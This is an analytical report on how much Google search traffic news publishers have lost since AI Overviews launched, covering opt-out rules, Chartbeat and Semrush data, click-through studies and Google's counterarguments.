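This refuses training on the whole site except its press kit. Much like Google-Extended, the first line names a use where robots.txt would normally name a crawler, so the rule doesn't stop anyone from fetching a page. Eight days earlier, Google had published a video explaining that the robots.txt standard covers crawling, not how content gets used, according to *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026). The new rule adds a preference about use to the file, and it works only if AI companies agree to respect it.

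Google plans to treat the shared rule as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site has a separate rule for that label, according to the announcement quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). Because Google-Extended covers both training and grounding in the Gemini assistant, a newspaper that refuses training through the shared rule will also lose its links in Gemini's answers. It can keep them by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that also lets Google train on its articles.

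Microsoft will let a publisher refuse training and set a different preference for grounding on each page (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). A publisher can also allow grounding in Microsoft's own products but refuse it in the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses.

None of the companies had begun to honour the shared rule when they announced it. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, Google is aiming for early 2027, and OpenAI expects to follow within months. Until then, publishers who want to refuse training need the older rules for each company. If a newspaper adds the shared rule, its bridge story will still appear in AI Overviews unless it also uses Google's separate AI opt-out.

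## How much search traffic have news publishers lost?

Bruell's Wall Street Journal article included estimates from Semrush, a company that sells search data, of how much Google search traffic several large publishers had lost. Some were badly wrong, and the Journal corrected them a day later, on 22 July. By then the search consultant Glenn Gabe had shared the first chart in a post that drew 28,000 views, according to PPC Land, and several technology sites had reprinted the first figures. *Publishers Are Ready to Block Google. Blocking Is Not a Strategy* (Gupta, 2026) compares the two versions. The table shows both, along with the Journal's corrected chart of twelve-month averages.

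| Publisher | June 2025 to June 2026, as first reported | June 2025 to June 2026, corrected | Change in twelve-month average, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today (national site) | down nearly 50% | down 18% | down 28% |
| Business Insider | down more than 85% | down 31% | down 43% |
| CNN | down about 25% | down 31% | – |
| Politico | down 23% | down 20% | – |
| The Washington Post | – | – | down 44% |
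| Reuters | – | – | down 35% |
| Time | – | – | down 27% |
| The Wall Street Journal | – | – | down 18% |
| People | – | – | down 3.2% |
| BBC | – | – | up about 15% |
| The Guardian | – | – | up about 16% |

People quote both kinds of corrected figure, often without saying which they mean. The June figures compare traffic from users in the United States that month with the same month a year earlier. The trailing twelve-month average smooths out good and bad months, and presumably compares the latest twelve months with the previous twelve. USA Today's losses of 18% and 28% are both correct because they come from different measures.

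USA Today and Business Insider did worse on the twelve-month measure than in June alone, which suggests that their steepest losses came earlier in the year. The World Cup, which began in June, may also have improved USA Today's result for that month, because its coverage of the tournament relied heavily on search.

After a fall of 18%, or even 28%, USA Today still has a lot of search traffic to lose by leaving Google. If the fall had been nearly half, Reed would have seemed to have almost no choice but to threaten to leave.

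### How the measurements work

Suppose a driver searches Google for the closed bridge, clicks the newspaper's link, and then opens a second article, about the council's road budget. The four common ways of measuring traffic count this visit differently.

The newspaper's own analytics software runs on its pages, so it records one visit from Google and two page views. Search Console records one click. These are the most direct counts, but publishers rarely release them, and those that do can choose the unit and period that suit them. People Inc. said Google supplied 25% of its traffic in the first quarter of 2026, down from more than half two years earlier. Unless its total traffic grew, its visits from Google at least halved. Semrush reports a fall of only 3.2% for People, but People is one of the company's dozens of titles and the periods differ, so both figures can be right.

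Chartbeat is an analytics company whose clients put its code on their pages. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* draws on more than 4,000 of its clients' sites in 70 countries. They aren't a random sample, and some don't publish news. If a reader arrives from a search and then opens another page on the same site, Chartbeat counts one page view from search and one "internal" page view. It calls a visit "dark social" when there is no record of where the visit came from and the reader doesn't seem to have typed the address. Most such visits probably come from emails, apps and private messages.

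Similarweb estimates a site's traffic by tracking the browsing of a panel of people and scaling up. This works tolerably well for a national news site, but much less well for a regional newspaper that few panel members ever visit.

Semrush estimates a site's search traffic from its rankings rather than from visits. It checks where the site ranks for a very large set of search terms, estimates how often people search for each term, and applies a typical click-through rate for that position. If 1,000 people a month search for "old bridge closed", a newspaper ranks third, and a tenth of searchers usually click the third result, Semrush estimates 100 visits a month. If an AI Overview has since halved the real click-through rate, the estimate will be too high until Semrush adjusts its assumptions. The method also works poorly for breaking news, because a phrase that nobody searched for last month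 has no search history to base an estimate on.

A publisher's own records are the best evidence of how much search traffic it has lost. Chartbeat's figures seem the most reliable for the whole industry, since they count real page views on many sites.

### The fall across Chartbeat's network

Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Chartbeat figures reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The decline was twice as steep as in the previous year. If that means referrals fell about 20% that year, these publishers now get slightly less than half the Google Search visits they got in July 2024. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that the decline in Discover traffic also steepened, while direct, internal and dark social traffic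 grew.

Figures like these depend heavily on the starting month. Earlier Chartbeat data from more than 2,500 news sites showed Google Search traffic down 33% and Discover down 21% in the year to November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. But *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that search traffic was down only 21% since May 2023. Both search figures can be true only if search traffic rose by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024. The US held a presidential election in November 2024, so the one-year comparison started from a high point. The 40% figure doesn't have this problem, and if anything the World Cup should have raised traffic in July 2026.

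Chartbeat also publishes the share of page views that come from search. In North America, it fell from 21% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12% a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). The share fell in nine of the ten regions Chartbeat tracks, including Central Asia, from 53% to 33%, and Northern Europe, from 19% to 13%. It rose only in Africa, from 41% to 46%.

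Southern (2026) warned in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a falling share doesn't prove that search sent fewer readers, because the share also falls when other traffic grows. But Chartbeat says that total traffic in its network has stayed steady. If that is also true for North America, page views from search there fell by about 43%, close to the 40% drop that Chartbeat measured directly for Google Search.

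Most of the North American drop happened over two quarters. The share fell from 21% to 16% in the last quarter of 2025 and to 13% in the first quarter of 2026, and it has barely moved since. This leveling off fits the third-quarter pause in USA Today Co.'s decline. The loss is also quite recent. In July 2025, search and Discover together still supplied 19% of referrals to the sites in an older Chartbeat series, up from 15.5% in January 2019, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*.

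Chartbeat often counts Discover as part of search. PPC Land (2026) reported that in February 2026 Discover supplied about 14.9% of global page views in Chartbeat's network and Google Search supplied 5.8%. The regional shares are so much higher than 5.8% that they almost certainly include Discover. If so, much of what Chartbeat calls search traffic doesn't come from a query.

### Total traffic has fallen less

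Total page views fell much less than Google Search visits, which dropped 40%. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) put average weekly page views across its network at 7.64 billion in 2024 and 7.19 billion in 2025, a fall of about 6%, which Chartbeat considers normal after a year with so many elections. Internal traffic grew from about 38% of page views in 2024 to 41% by the end of 2025, and dark social from about 7% to 10% by January 2026. Chatbots have replaced very little of the lost search traffic. ChatGPT's referrals more than tripled in a year, but Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* (2026) still put all AI chatbots at under 1% of page views.

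Similarweb's numbers look much worse, but the drop they show probably exaggerates the underlying trend. US visits to top news sites from all sources fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to a chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). That is because the comparison starts in an election month, the chart's peak, and ends in late summer.

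Requests for adverts are a more indirect measure of traffic. Ozone, whose advertising network includes the Guardian, News UK and The Wall Street Journal, counts the requests that publishers' pages send. PPC Land (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026 these fell 32% to 37% from a year earlier in the United States and 39% to 41% in the UK. Requests also fall when publishers put fewer adverts on each page, so the figures don't directly measure lost readers. But falls this large at big publishers would be unlikely if traffic had held steady. Chartbeat's network total may hide bad results in these two countries.

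### More searches end without a click

Researchers can also look for the loss by tracking searchers instead of sites. According to SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), 68.01% of US Google searches between January and April 2026 were zero-click, up from 60.45% in 2024. SparkToro, an audience research company, used data from Similarweb's panel of desktop and mobile browsers and assumed that two-thirds of searches happen on phones.

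The study leaves out searches in Google's own mobile app, where SparkToro expects the zero-click rate to be higher because Google keeps people on its own pages even more aggressively. However, the study may overstate the rate on phones, because SparkToro treated ten seconds of inactivity there as the end of a search. Someone who reads a long AI Overview for fifteen seconds and then taps a link might count as not having clicked, although SparkToro says that what people did after such a pause looked like a new journey.

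The comparison with 2024 is less reliable than the 2026 figure because the 2024 data came from a different panel, run by Datos. *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* (Search Engine Land, 2026) advised caution for this reason. SparkToro also reports that the share of searches with at least one click fell by 9.5 percentage points, while the zero-click share rose by only 7.6. These changes should be equal if every search either gets a click or doesn't. Depending on which figure is right, the share of searches with a click fell by between 19% and 23% in relative terms.

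This study is only background for news publishers because it covers all searches, including those for the weather or a pair of shoes, and counts clicks on adverts and on Google's own sites, such as YouTube. Extra searches don't seem to be making up for the lost clicks, at least on desktop computers. MediaPost's *Search Is Alive* (2026), citing Datos, described traditional desktop search activity as flat or slightly declining.

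The study also ended before Google's big redesign of May 2026. Only 0.34% of searches led to AI Mode in those four months, so any effect of sending more people there would appear only in later data.

### A study in which search traffic rose

In May 2026 the search marketing firm XSquareSEO published a study of 44 large US publishing sites. Using Semrush estimates, it found that their combined search traffic rose about 5%, from 54.6 billion visits before the launch of AI Overviews to 57.3 billion after it (Salivio, 2026, *Google search traffic shifts towards big publishers*).

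This is compatible with a steep recent fall. Rijo's *Study* describes each period as 24 months long. In an invented example, a publisher gets 100 visits a month throughout the first period, then 130 a month for the first 14 months of the second and 70 a month for the last ten. Its average rises 5% to 105, even though it finishes 30% below where it began. In Chartbeat's data, the sharp drop in North America came only in late 2025, well over a year after AI Overviews launched, so a long average could easily hide it.

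The Semrush method is a second reason for caution, because its estimates may not fully allow for lower click-through rates. If they don't, they measure a site's prominence in Google more than its readership. The study is decent evidence of which publishers Google ranks well, but much weaker evidence of total visits.

Its results for individual publishers also differ from those in the Journal's chart, although Semrush supplied the data for both. The Wall Street Journal lost 35.5% in the study and 18% in the chart. The Washington Post lost about 35% in the study and 44% in the chart. The different periods covered probably account for much of the difference, so a single publisher's percentage loss is hard to interpret without its dates.

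### Will Google traffic halve by late 2027?

In July 2026, the British trade publication Press Gazette published a forecast that Google traffic to leading UK publishers would halve by the third quarter of 2027. The forecast appeared in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece on a study commissioned by the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. For the study, the consultancy DJB Strategies analysed six months of traffic at eight large UK groups, covering 10.8 billion page views.

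Reeves based the forecast on a single figure, the 7.1% fall in Google Search referrals between the first and second quarters of 2025, and assumed that referrals would keep falling by 7.1% every quarter. At that rate, they would drop to 48% of their level in the first quarter of 2025 by the third quarter of 2027.

A single quarterly change is weak evidence for a forecast two years ahead, because news and reading habits vary with the season and the AOP's figure doesn't compare the spring with the previous spring. The data was also a year old when the piece appeared. But the assumed rate is about 25% a year, and Chartbeat's publishers then lost 40% in a year and may already have lost half of their July 2024 traffic. So Reeves's date could be too late, at least for publishers like those in Chartbeat's network, unless the levelling-off seen in North America during 2026 lasts.

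In the AOP study, news publishers' traffic fell by around 5% a quarter, compared with 18% for consumer and business titles. If it kept falling at that 5% rate, news publishers' traffic would halve in the third quarter of 2028.

In a Reuters Institute survey, 280 media leaders from 51 countries expected search referrals to fall by an average of 43% over three years, according to the University of Oxford. Some publishers already plan for a complete loss. Digiday's *How publishers are modeling* describes a dashboard at Time that lets managers simulate losing all traffic from Google and see the effect on engagement and revenue.

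### Which publishers lost most?

Small publishers lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, search referrals fell 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at medium-sized sites and 22% at sites with more than 100,000, according to the Chartbeat data in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). If Chartbeat sorted sites by their size at the end of the period, part of this gap might exist because some sites were counted as small after losing so many readers. That seems unlikely to explain a difference of 38 percentage points, though.

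Nearly all the companies that talked in July about blocking Google are in the large group, so they have probably lost a smaller share of their search traffic than a typical local site has.

Changes in search traffic also varied widely among large publishers. In the 44-publisher study, The New York Times gained 39%, the BBC 23% and AP News 20%, while SFGate lost 57%, Vox 54% and The Atlantic 52%, PPC Land reported. Salivio says the biggest institutional brands and sports outlets gained at the expense of digital-native and mid-sized titles. That is roughly right, but The Washington Post and Bloomberg are also major brands, and each lost more than a third.

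Even at The New York Times, Google search's share of traffic fell from 44% to about 36% in three years, according to Similarweb data cited in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The share may have fallen only because the newspaper gained readers faster from other sources than from Google.

Publishers' losses depend at least as much on what they write about as on their size. In the AOP's quarterly comparison, Google referrals rose 4% for opinion pieces and fell 4% for ordinary news reports, but fell more than 20% for how-to guides. Finance how-tos lost 52% and food how-tos 54%. Sport gained 37%, although the sporting calendar may explain much of a change between two quarters. People Inc., which publishes recipes on Allrecipes and finance explainers on Investopedia, is more exposed to these losses than Reuters or Politico.

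## How much of the loss do AI answers cause?

AI Overviews probably account for less than half of the recent fall in publishers' search traffic. In the best study so far, people clicked on outside websites about 40% less often when an AI Overview appeared. Many searches don't show one, so the loss across all searches is probably between 8% and 19%. By comparison, hundreds of publishers in Chartbeat's data lost 40% of their Google Search visits in a single year.

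The effect is hard to measure because nobody can see what a reader would have done without the AI summary. A driver asking about the old bridge might have clicked on the newspaper's article, or might have learned enough from the headline and left. To estimate how often each happens, researchers compare searches that show AI Overviews with similar searches that don't, and some of these comparisons are much better than others.

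### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) made the most reliable comparison by hiding AI Overviews from randomly chosen participants. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Their registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, called for about 1,500. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and to have a recent history of ordinary browsing on a desktop computer.

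Each person installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension also put them at random into one of three groups:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each summary as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode for every search.

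Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure, so they had little reason to behave differently because of the study.

The first draft, from April 2026, reported that AI Overviews cut clicks by 38%. The latest version, dated 17 June 2026, gives 39.8%, according to PPC Land. Both figures apply only to searches that would normally trigger an AI Overview, about 41% of the total. On those searches, people in the latest version made 0.37 clicks per search when they saw the summary and 0.62 when the extension hid it. The counts cover unpaid clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the page, including the summary. AI Overviews also raised the share of zero-click searches from 54% to 73%.

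The percentage depends on the starting point. Showing AI Overviews cut clicks by about 40%, so hiding them raised clicks by about two-thirds. Search Engine Journal confused the two when it reported that clicks rose 38% after the researchers removed the summaries.

The extension changed nothing on pages without an AI Overview, so clicks on those pages help show whether the two groups had similar clicking habits. In the April draft, the first group made 0.63 clicks per search on those pages and the second made 0.66, a gap that could easily be chance. The groups' habits therefore seem similar, and the missing summaries explain why the second group clicked more on searches that would normally show one.

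Nearly all of the effect came from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 87% of them. In the April draft, those Overviews cut clicks per search by 47%, from 0.60 to 0.32. Overviews lower down had no measurable effect. Google decides where each one goes, so the kind of search may explain part of the difference between positions. The first ordinary result lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12.

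The effect was clear for informational searches, such as "why did the old bridge close", which made up 71% of the sample. For searches aimed at buying something or reaching a particular site, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A publisher probably keeps most of its visits from readers who type its name into Google. The effect was larger among people over 37 and among those who felt comfortable with AI tools.

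AI Overviews didn't make people more satisfied with Google. At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction and the quality of the information at about 4 out of 5. Such coarse ratings might not reflect a few seconds saved on each search.

People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, at 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.53 for people who saw Google as usual. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, so the gap per question is probably wider. But many people in this group removed the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. The result is only suggestive, especially since people outside the study can choose when to use AI Mode.

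The experiment covered two weeks of desktop searches and clicks to every kind of website. It can't show whether phone users react the same way, or whether news sites lose more or less than shops and forums.

### Comparisons without random assignment

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) provides the next best evidence. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but didn't begin rolling them out in the European Union until early 2025, so the study compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles, and about 530,000 with the French versions.

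After the launch, average monthly visits from search engines fell to 84.3% of their earlier level for the English articles and 89.2% for the German versions. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 94.5%, so the main result is that English articles lost about 5.5% relative to German ones. The paper's version of 27 October 2026 gives the loss as 5.45% against German and 4.82% against French. An earlier version gave about 15%, which Xu and colleagues and others have quoted.

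The effect on Americans was larger than these percentages, because they make up only about 40% of English Wikipedia's audience. If the whole loss came from them, their visits fell by about 13%. That estimate is probably a little too high, because Google launched AI Overviews in other countries later in 2024.

The method assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers tested how far this could be wrong and found that their result stays statistically significant as long as later drift between the languages is no more than 40% of the largest drift before the launch, or 35% when English is compared with French. That leaves only modest room for error. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a much larger fall of 16.5%, but the researchers gave it less weight because it covers a shorter period and a less similar audience.

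Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, compared visits to result pages with and without an AI Overview, but could not measure change over time. Their employer, the Pew Research Center, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the Overview in only about 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

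Some of this gap could come from the searches themselves, because long questions are more likely to trigger an AI Overview and might get fewer clicks anyway. The gap remained when the Pew researchers allowed for the length and phrasing of queries and for each person's habits, but they don't claim that AI Overviews caused it. They collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so they probably misclassified some searches. Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported.

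The experiment offers a check on Pew's kind of comparison. In the April draft, people who saw Google as usual made 0.38 clicks on searches with an AI Overview and 0.63 on searches without one, a gap of 40%. The randomised comparison gave 38%. Simply comparing the two kinds of search was therefore nearly right for these participants, so Pew's gap of 47% looks more believable.

The search marketing industry has produced larger figures. Law (2026), in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, compared 300,000 search terms for Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for improving a site's ranking. Half of the terms triggered an AI Overview in December 2025, and the other half were informational terms that didn't. Law looked at the click-through rate on desktop computers for the page ranked first:

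| Search terms | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With an AI Overview by 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Informational, without an AI Overview | 7.6% | 3.9% |

Law assumed that the rates in both groups would have fallen by the same proportion if Google had never launched AI Overviews. The rate in the first row would then have dropped to 3.7%. It actually dropped to 1.6%, 58% lower than that.

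The 58% estimate probably overstates the effect. Google chooses where to show AI Overviews, and it presumably favours questions that a short answer can settle. Clicks on those searches may have fallen anyway as other features of the results page improved. The estimate also applies only to the top result, and the same method gives 19% for the tenth, so a publisher can't apply 58% to all of its search traffic.

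*AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, tracks 53 brands. On searches with an AI Overview, their click-through rate fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% in December, then recovered to 2.4% by February 2026. On searches without one, it rose from 2.8% to 3.8% over the same 14 months. If both rates would otherwise have changed by the same proportion, the rate on searches with AI Overviews ended about 45% lower than it would have without them.

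The recovery is uncertain, partly because it rests on only two months. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) also pointed out that Seer's low point for July 2025 was 0.57% in an earlier edition and 1.8% in the new one. The new edition covers more brands and more kinds of search, which probably explains the difference.

Seer's data also shows that a click-through rate can fall without any loss of readers. In October 2025, the rate for brands that Google cited in AI Overviews dropped from 2.52% to 1.21% because their impressions more than doubled while their clicks stayed at about 400,000 a month. In November, their clicks fell by a quarter.

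For every million impressions on informational searches, brands got about 33,500 clicks when there was no AI Overview, 20,700 when an AI Overview linked to them, and 9,400 when one appeared without linking to them. The link may not explain the whole gap between cited and uncited brands, since Google probably cites pages that suit the query better.

### How often AI Overviews appear

An AI Overview can only take clicks on searches where Google shows one. Estimates of how often that happens differ about threefold:

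| Source | Searches counted | Period | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US queries, run by a program | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | All Google searches by a panel of US adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Seer Interactive | Informational queries tracked for brands | Early 2026 | 36% |
| Agarwal and Sen | All Google searches by US desktop Chrome users | January–February 2026 | 41–42% |

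A study by Aral and colleagues, which Agarwal and Sen cite, found 67% for a set of queries that the researchers had selected themselves.

The estimates differ partly because of timing. The Pew panel and the experiment both recorded ordinary people's searches, but ten months apart, while Google was expanding AI Overviews.

The choice of queries matters at least as much. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 64.7% of questions but only 9.5% of other queries. The share was 84.3% for queries beginning with "how", 58.1% for queries of six words or more, and 3.4% for two-word queries. Their sample came from Google's list of trending searches, and half of it was about sport, where people often type only the names of two teams. Such a list will give a much lower figure than ordinary searches for recipes, symptoms and repairs.

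Most news subjects have some of the lowest rates of AI Overviews. The summaries appeared on 7.5% of trending politics queries and 9.8% of sports queries, compared with 26.2% for business and finance and 39.9% for science. A big event can raise the overall rate temporarily. On 2 April 2026, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission around the Moon, nearly a third of the day's trending queries showed an AI Overview.

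### From clicks per search to lost traffic

A rough estimate of the total loss is the share of searches with an AI Overview multiplied by the fall in clicks when one appears. The lower of the experiment's two figures for that fall is 38%. At that rate, the loss is about 8% of all clicks if AI Overviews appear on 20% of searches (20% × 38%), and about 18% if they appear on 48%.

In the April draft's experiment, people made 0.52 clicks per search when they saw Google as usual and 0.64 when the extension hid the summaries, a loss of 19% across all searches, with or without an AI Overview. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw Google as usual made about 51 clicks each and those with the summaries hidden made about 60, a loss of about 15%. The shortcut of multiplying 42% by 38% gives 16%, so it works fairly well.

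The calculation can be badly wrong for a single publisher because it treats every search as average. A politics site whose searches match the trending sample would lose 7.5% × 38%, or about 3%. A site that gets its visits from "how" questions would lose about 32%. This fits the Association of Online Publishers' study, in which how-to guides lost far more Google traffic than news reports.

The estimate also compares a world with AI Overviews to one without them, whereas publishers compare one year with the next. Americans had already been seeing AI Overviews for over a year by July 2025, when Chartbeat's 40% fall begins, so only growth in AI Overviews since then can explain a further drop. If they spread from 20% of searches to 48% over the following year, clicks would fall from about 92% of their level without AI Overviews to about 82%, a drop of between 11% and 12%.

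The estimated fall is larger if AI Overviews also became better at replacing clicks. Ahrefs's estimate of the share of clicks lost by the top result rose from 34.5% in its April 2025 study to 58% in the later one. With those figures, the same increase in coverage gives a fall of about 22%, a little over half of what Chartbeat measured. This estimate is generous because it applies the top result's loss to every result.

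Based on the experiment's figure, the loss would have been about 40% even if Google had gone from showing no AI Overviews to showing one on every search. A publisher that has lost more than that has almost certainly lost readers for other reasons too.

AI Mode may be one of them. The calculation leaves it out, and it had over a billion monthly users by May 2026, according to PPC Land. Few searches led to AI Mode in early 2026, so it can't explain much of the earlier decline. Nobody seems to have measured its effect well since Google's May redesign.

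### Other possible causes

In Law's data, the click-through rate for the top result also halved on searches that didn't show an AI Overview. Law blames other features that answer a question on the results page or push links down, such as maps, featured snippets and the Top Stories box of news headlines. For Seer's brands, the rate rose on searches without AI Overviews, so this decline may not be universal. But Seer also found that the rate fell during 2025 on commercial searches, which rarely show AI Overviews, and concluded that something other than AI Overviews was causing that fall.

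Wikipedia's figures also suggest that AI Overviews caused only part of the loss. Visits from search engines to the German articles fell by nearly 11%, about two-thirds of the percentage drop for the English articles, in a period when German readers didn't have AI Overviews by default. Some of this drop may be seasonal, because the earlier months were mostly winter and the later ones included the summer. A study of English Wikipedia alone could easily have attributed the whole drop there to AI Overviews.

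Google regularly changes how it ranks pages. A ranking update in December 2025 took 18 days to roll out and had large effects on many sites, according to a Search Engine Roundtable report summarised in Briefly's *January 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). The update came in the middle of the steepest fall in Chartbeat's North American data.

But a ranking update mostly moves clicks from one site to another. To hurt hundreds of publishers at once, it would have to move clicks to other kinds of site. Some evidence points to such a shift. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of Search, has said that people increasingly choose forums, videos and podcasts. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* replied that the trend may partly reflect Google favouring Reddit, which it pays, and YouTube, which it owns. Google says its deal with Reddit does not affect Reddit's prominence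 in search.

AI Overviews may themselves be part of this shift. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit is one of the sites the summaries link to most.

**Chatbots.** Someone who asks ChatGPT about the bridge may never search Google at all. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which people who adopted chatbots made fewer web searches. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that after ChatGPT's launch, popular Wikipedia articles lost more readers if they resembled what ChatGPT writes.

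Chatbots could therefore explain part of the decline in German and French, but are unlikely to explain a 40% fall in a year. Datos found desktop search activity flat or only slightly down, so people were still searching but must have been clicking less, or clicking on other sites.

People read less news in a quiet year, which matters a lot for comparisons that start with the American election of November 2024. But a lack of news doesn't fit Chartbeat's more recent data, in which total page views stayed steady while visits from Google Search fell sharply. A quiet year should have reduced direct visits too.

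Some publishers were losing search traffic before AI Overviews existed. UCLA Anderson Review reported that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews were generally available for only the last 11 months of that period. Articles about AI answers often cite the figure, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came before AI Overviews.

A shift of clicks to forums and video seems the most likely of these causes to have had a large effect. It would explain how publishers could lose so much while the number of searches barely changed. The size of the shift is difficult to estimate without click data from Google.

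### Google's case

Google denies that there is a large overall loss. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that total unpaid clicks to websites were "relatively stable year-over-year". She said people were searching more and asking longer questions, and that AI Overviews showed them more links. She also said some sites were losing traffic and others gaining it as tastes changed. Robby Stein, another Google executive, told a Reuters conference that outbound clicks were "largely stable" (*Google executive sees AI search as expansion for web*, LexisNexis).

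Even if Reid's claim is true, publishers could have lost much of their traffic from Google. If news sites received 5% of Google's clicks (an invented figure) and lost 40% of them, the total would fall by only 2%. Growth in clicks to forums or shops could easily offset that drop.

The dates also limit her claim. She complained that some critics relied on traffic changes from before AI features launched. But a comparison of August 2025 with August 2024 starts three months after AI Overviews reached all American users, so it leaves out any loss from the launch. It also ends before the sharp fall that Chartbeat recorded in North America in late 2025.

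The experiment doesn't support the idea that AI Overviews make people search more. In the April draft, people who saw them made about 98 searches in two weeks, and people who didn't made about 93. The difference could be due to chance, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be more than 10% in either direction. Two weeks may also be too short for people to discover that they can ask Google new kinds of questions. Google could still be right that AI Overviews increase searching, but there is little public evidence for it.

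In July 2026, Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, said that its AI features send billions of clicks a week. Google also says that Search as a whole sends billions a day. Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* pointed out that neither number comes with a baseline or a method. The numbers are also too vague to show AI's share of the total, which would be about 3% if AI features sent two billion clicks a week and Search sent nine billion a day, but 64% if AI features sent nine billion a week and Search sent two billion a day.

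Fox also said Google was improving its links. One feature lets readers pick preferred sources, and Google then labels links to those sources in AI answers. Google reported that the label roughly doubled click-through rates, according to PPC Land. Readers presumably pick sites they already like, so other publishers probably wouldn't see the same gain.

Google also argues that the remaining clicks are worth more. Reid said Google was sending slightly more quality clicks than a year earlier, defining these as clicks where the user doesn't quickly return to the results. On this view, AI Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", where the user sees that the page isn't what they wanted and goes straight back.

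If Google's argument is right, the clicks people still make after seeing an AI Overview should be better on average. The June version of the experiment tested this by measuring how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they spent on the page. None of these differed meaningfully between people who saw AI Overviews and people who didn't. That is fairly direct evidence against Google's argument, at least for desktop users.

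Readers don't necessarily lose out when a publisher loses a click. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, call a search "good abandonment" when the user finds the answer on the results page and leaves satisfied.

Google could settle much of this dispute by hiding AI Overviews from a random group of its users, including those on phones, and publishing the change in clicks to news sites. The same paper shows how easily a search company could run such an experiment, since Hwang and colleagues tested their measure of success on about 4,000 randomised experiments that had already run on a live search service.

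Google has instead begun to show each site its own figures. On 1 December 2026, it added clicks to the Search Console reports on AI features. According to Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Google said that half of the sites that get daily impressions in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales, a publishing consultant, found that this wasn't true of most of the sites he checked. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, found that ten sites had a combined rate in AI features of less than half their rate in web search. Other site owners reported rates that were worse, similar or better, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*.

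Google counts an impression for a link in an AI answer only when the link comes into view, which raises the click-through rate for AI links. Google doesn't say whether the reports include clicks from Top Stories boxes inside AI Overviews, so some of the clicks may come from those boxes. The rate also doesn't measure how many readers would have clicked on an ordinary result without the summary.

The gap was wider in Discover, where AI features supplied a large share of impressions but a much smaller share of clicks on most of the publisher sites that Wilson-Beales checked. People may learn enough from the summaries that they don't open the article, or Google may be adding summaries to stories that few people would have opened anyway.

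## What would a full block cost a publisher?

If People Inc. blocked Googlebot today, it would probably lose $11 million to $30 million in revenue every quarter, or 4% to 12% of its digital revenue. This is a rough estimate from the company's published figures. No large news publisher is known to have fully blocked Google, so nobody has measured the cost directly. The nearest evidence comes from news sites that blocked AI companies' crawlers, and from publishers in Germany and Spain that lost part of their presence in Google in 2014.

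### What would disappear

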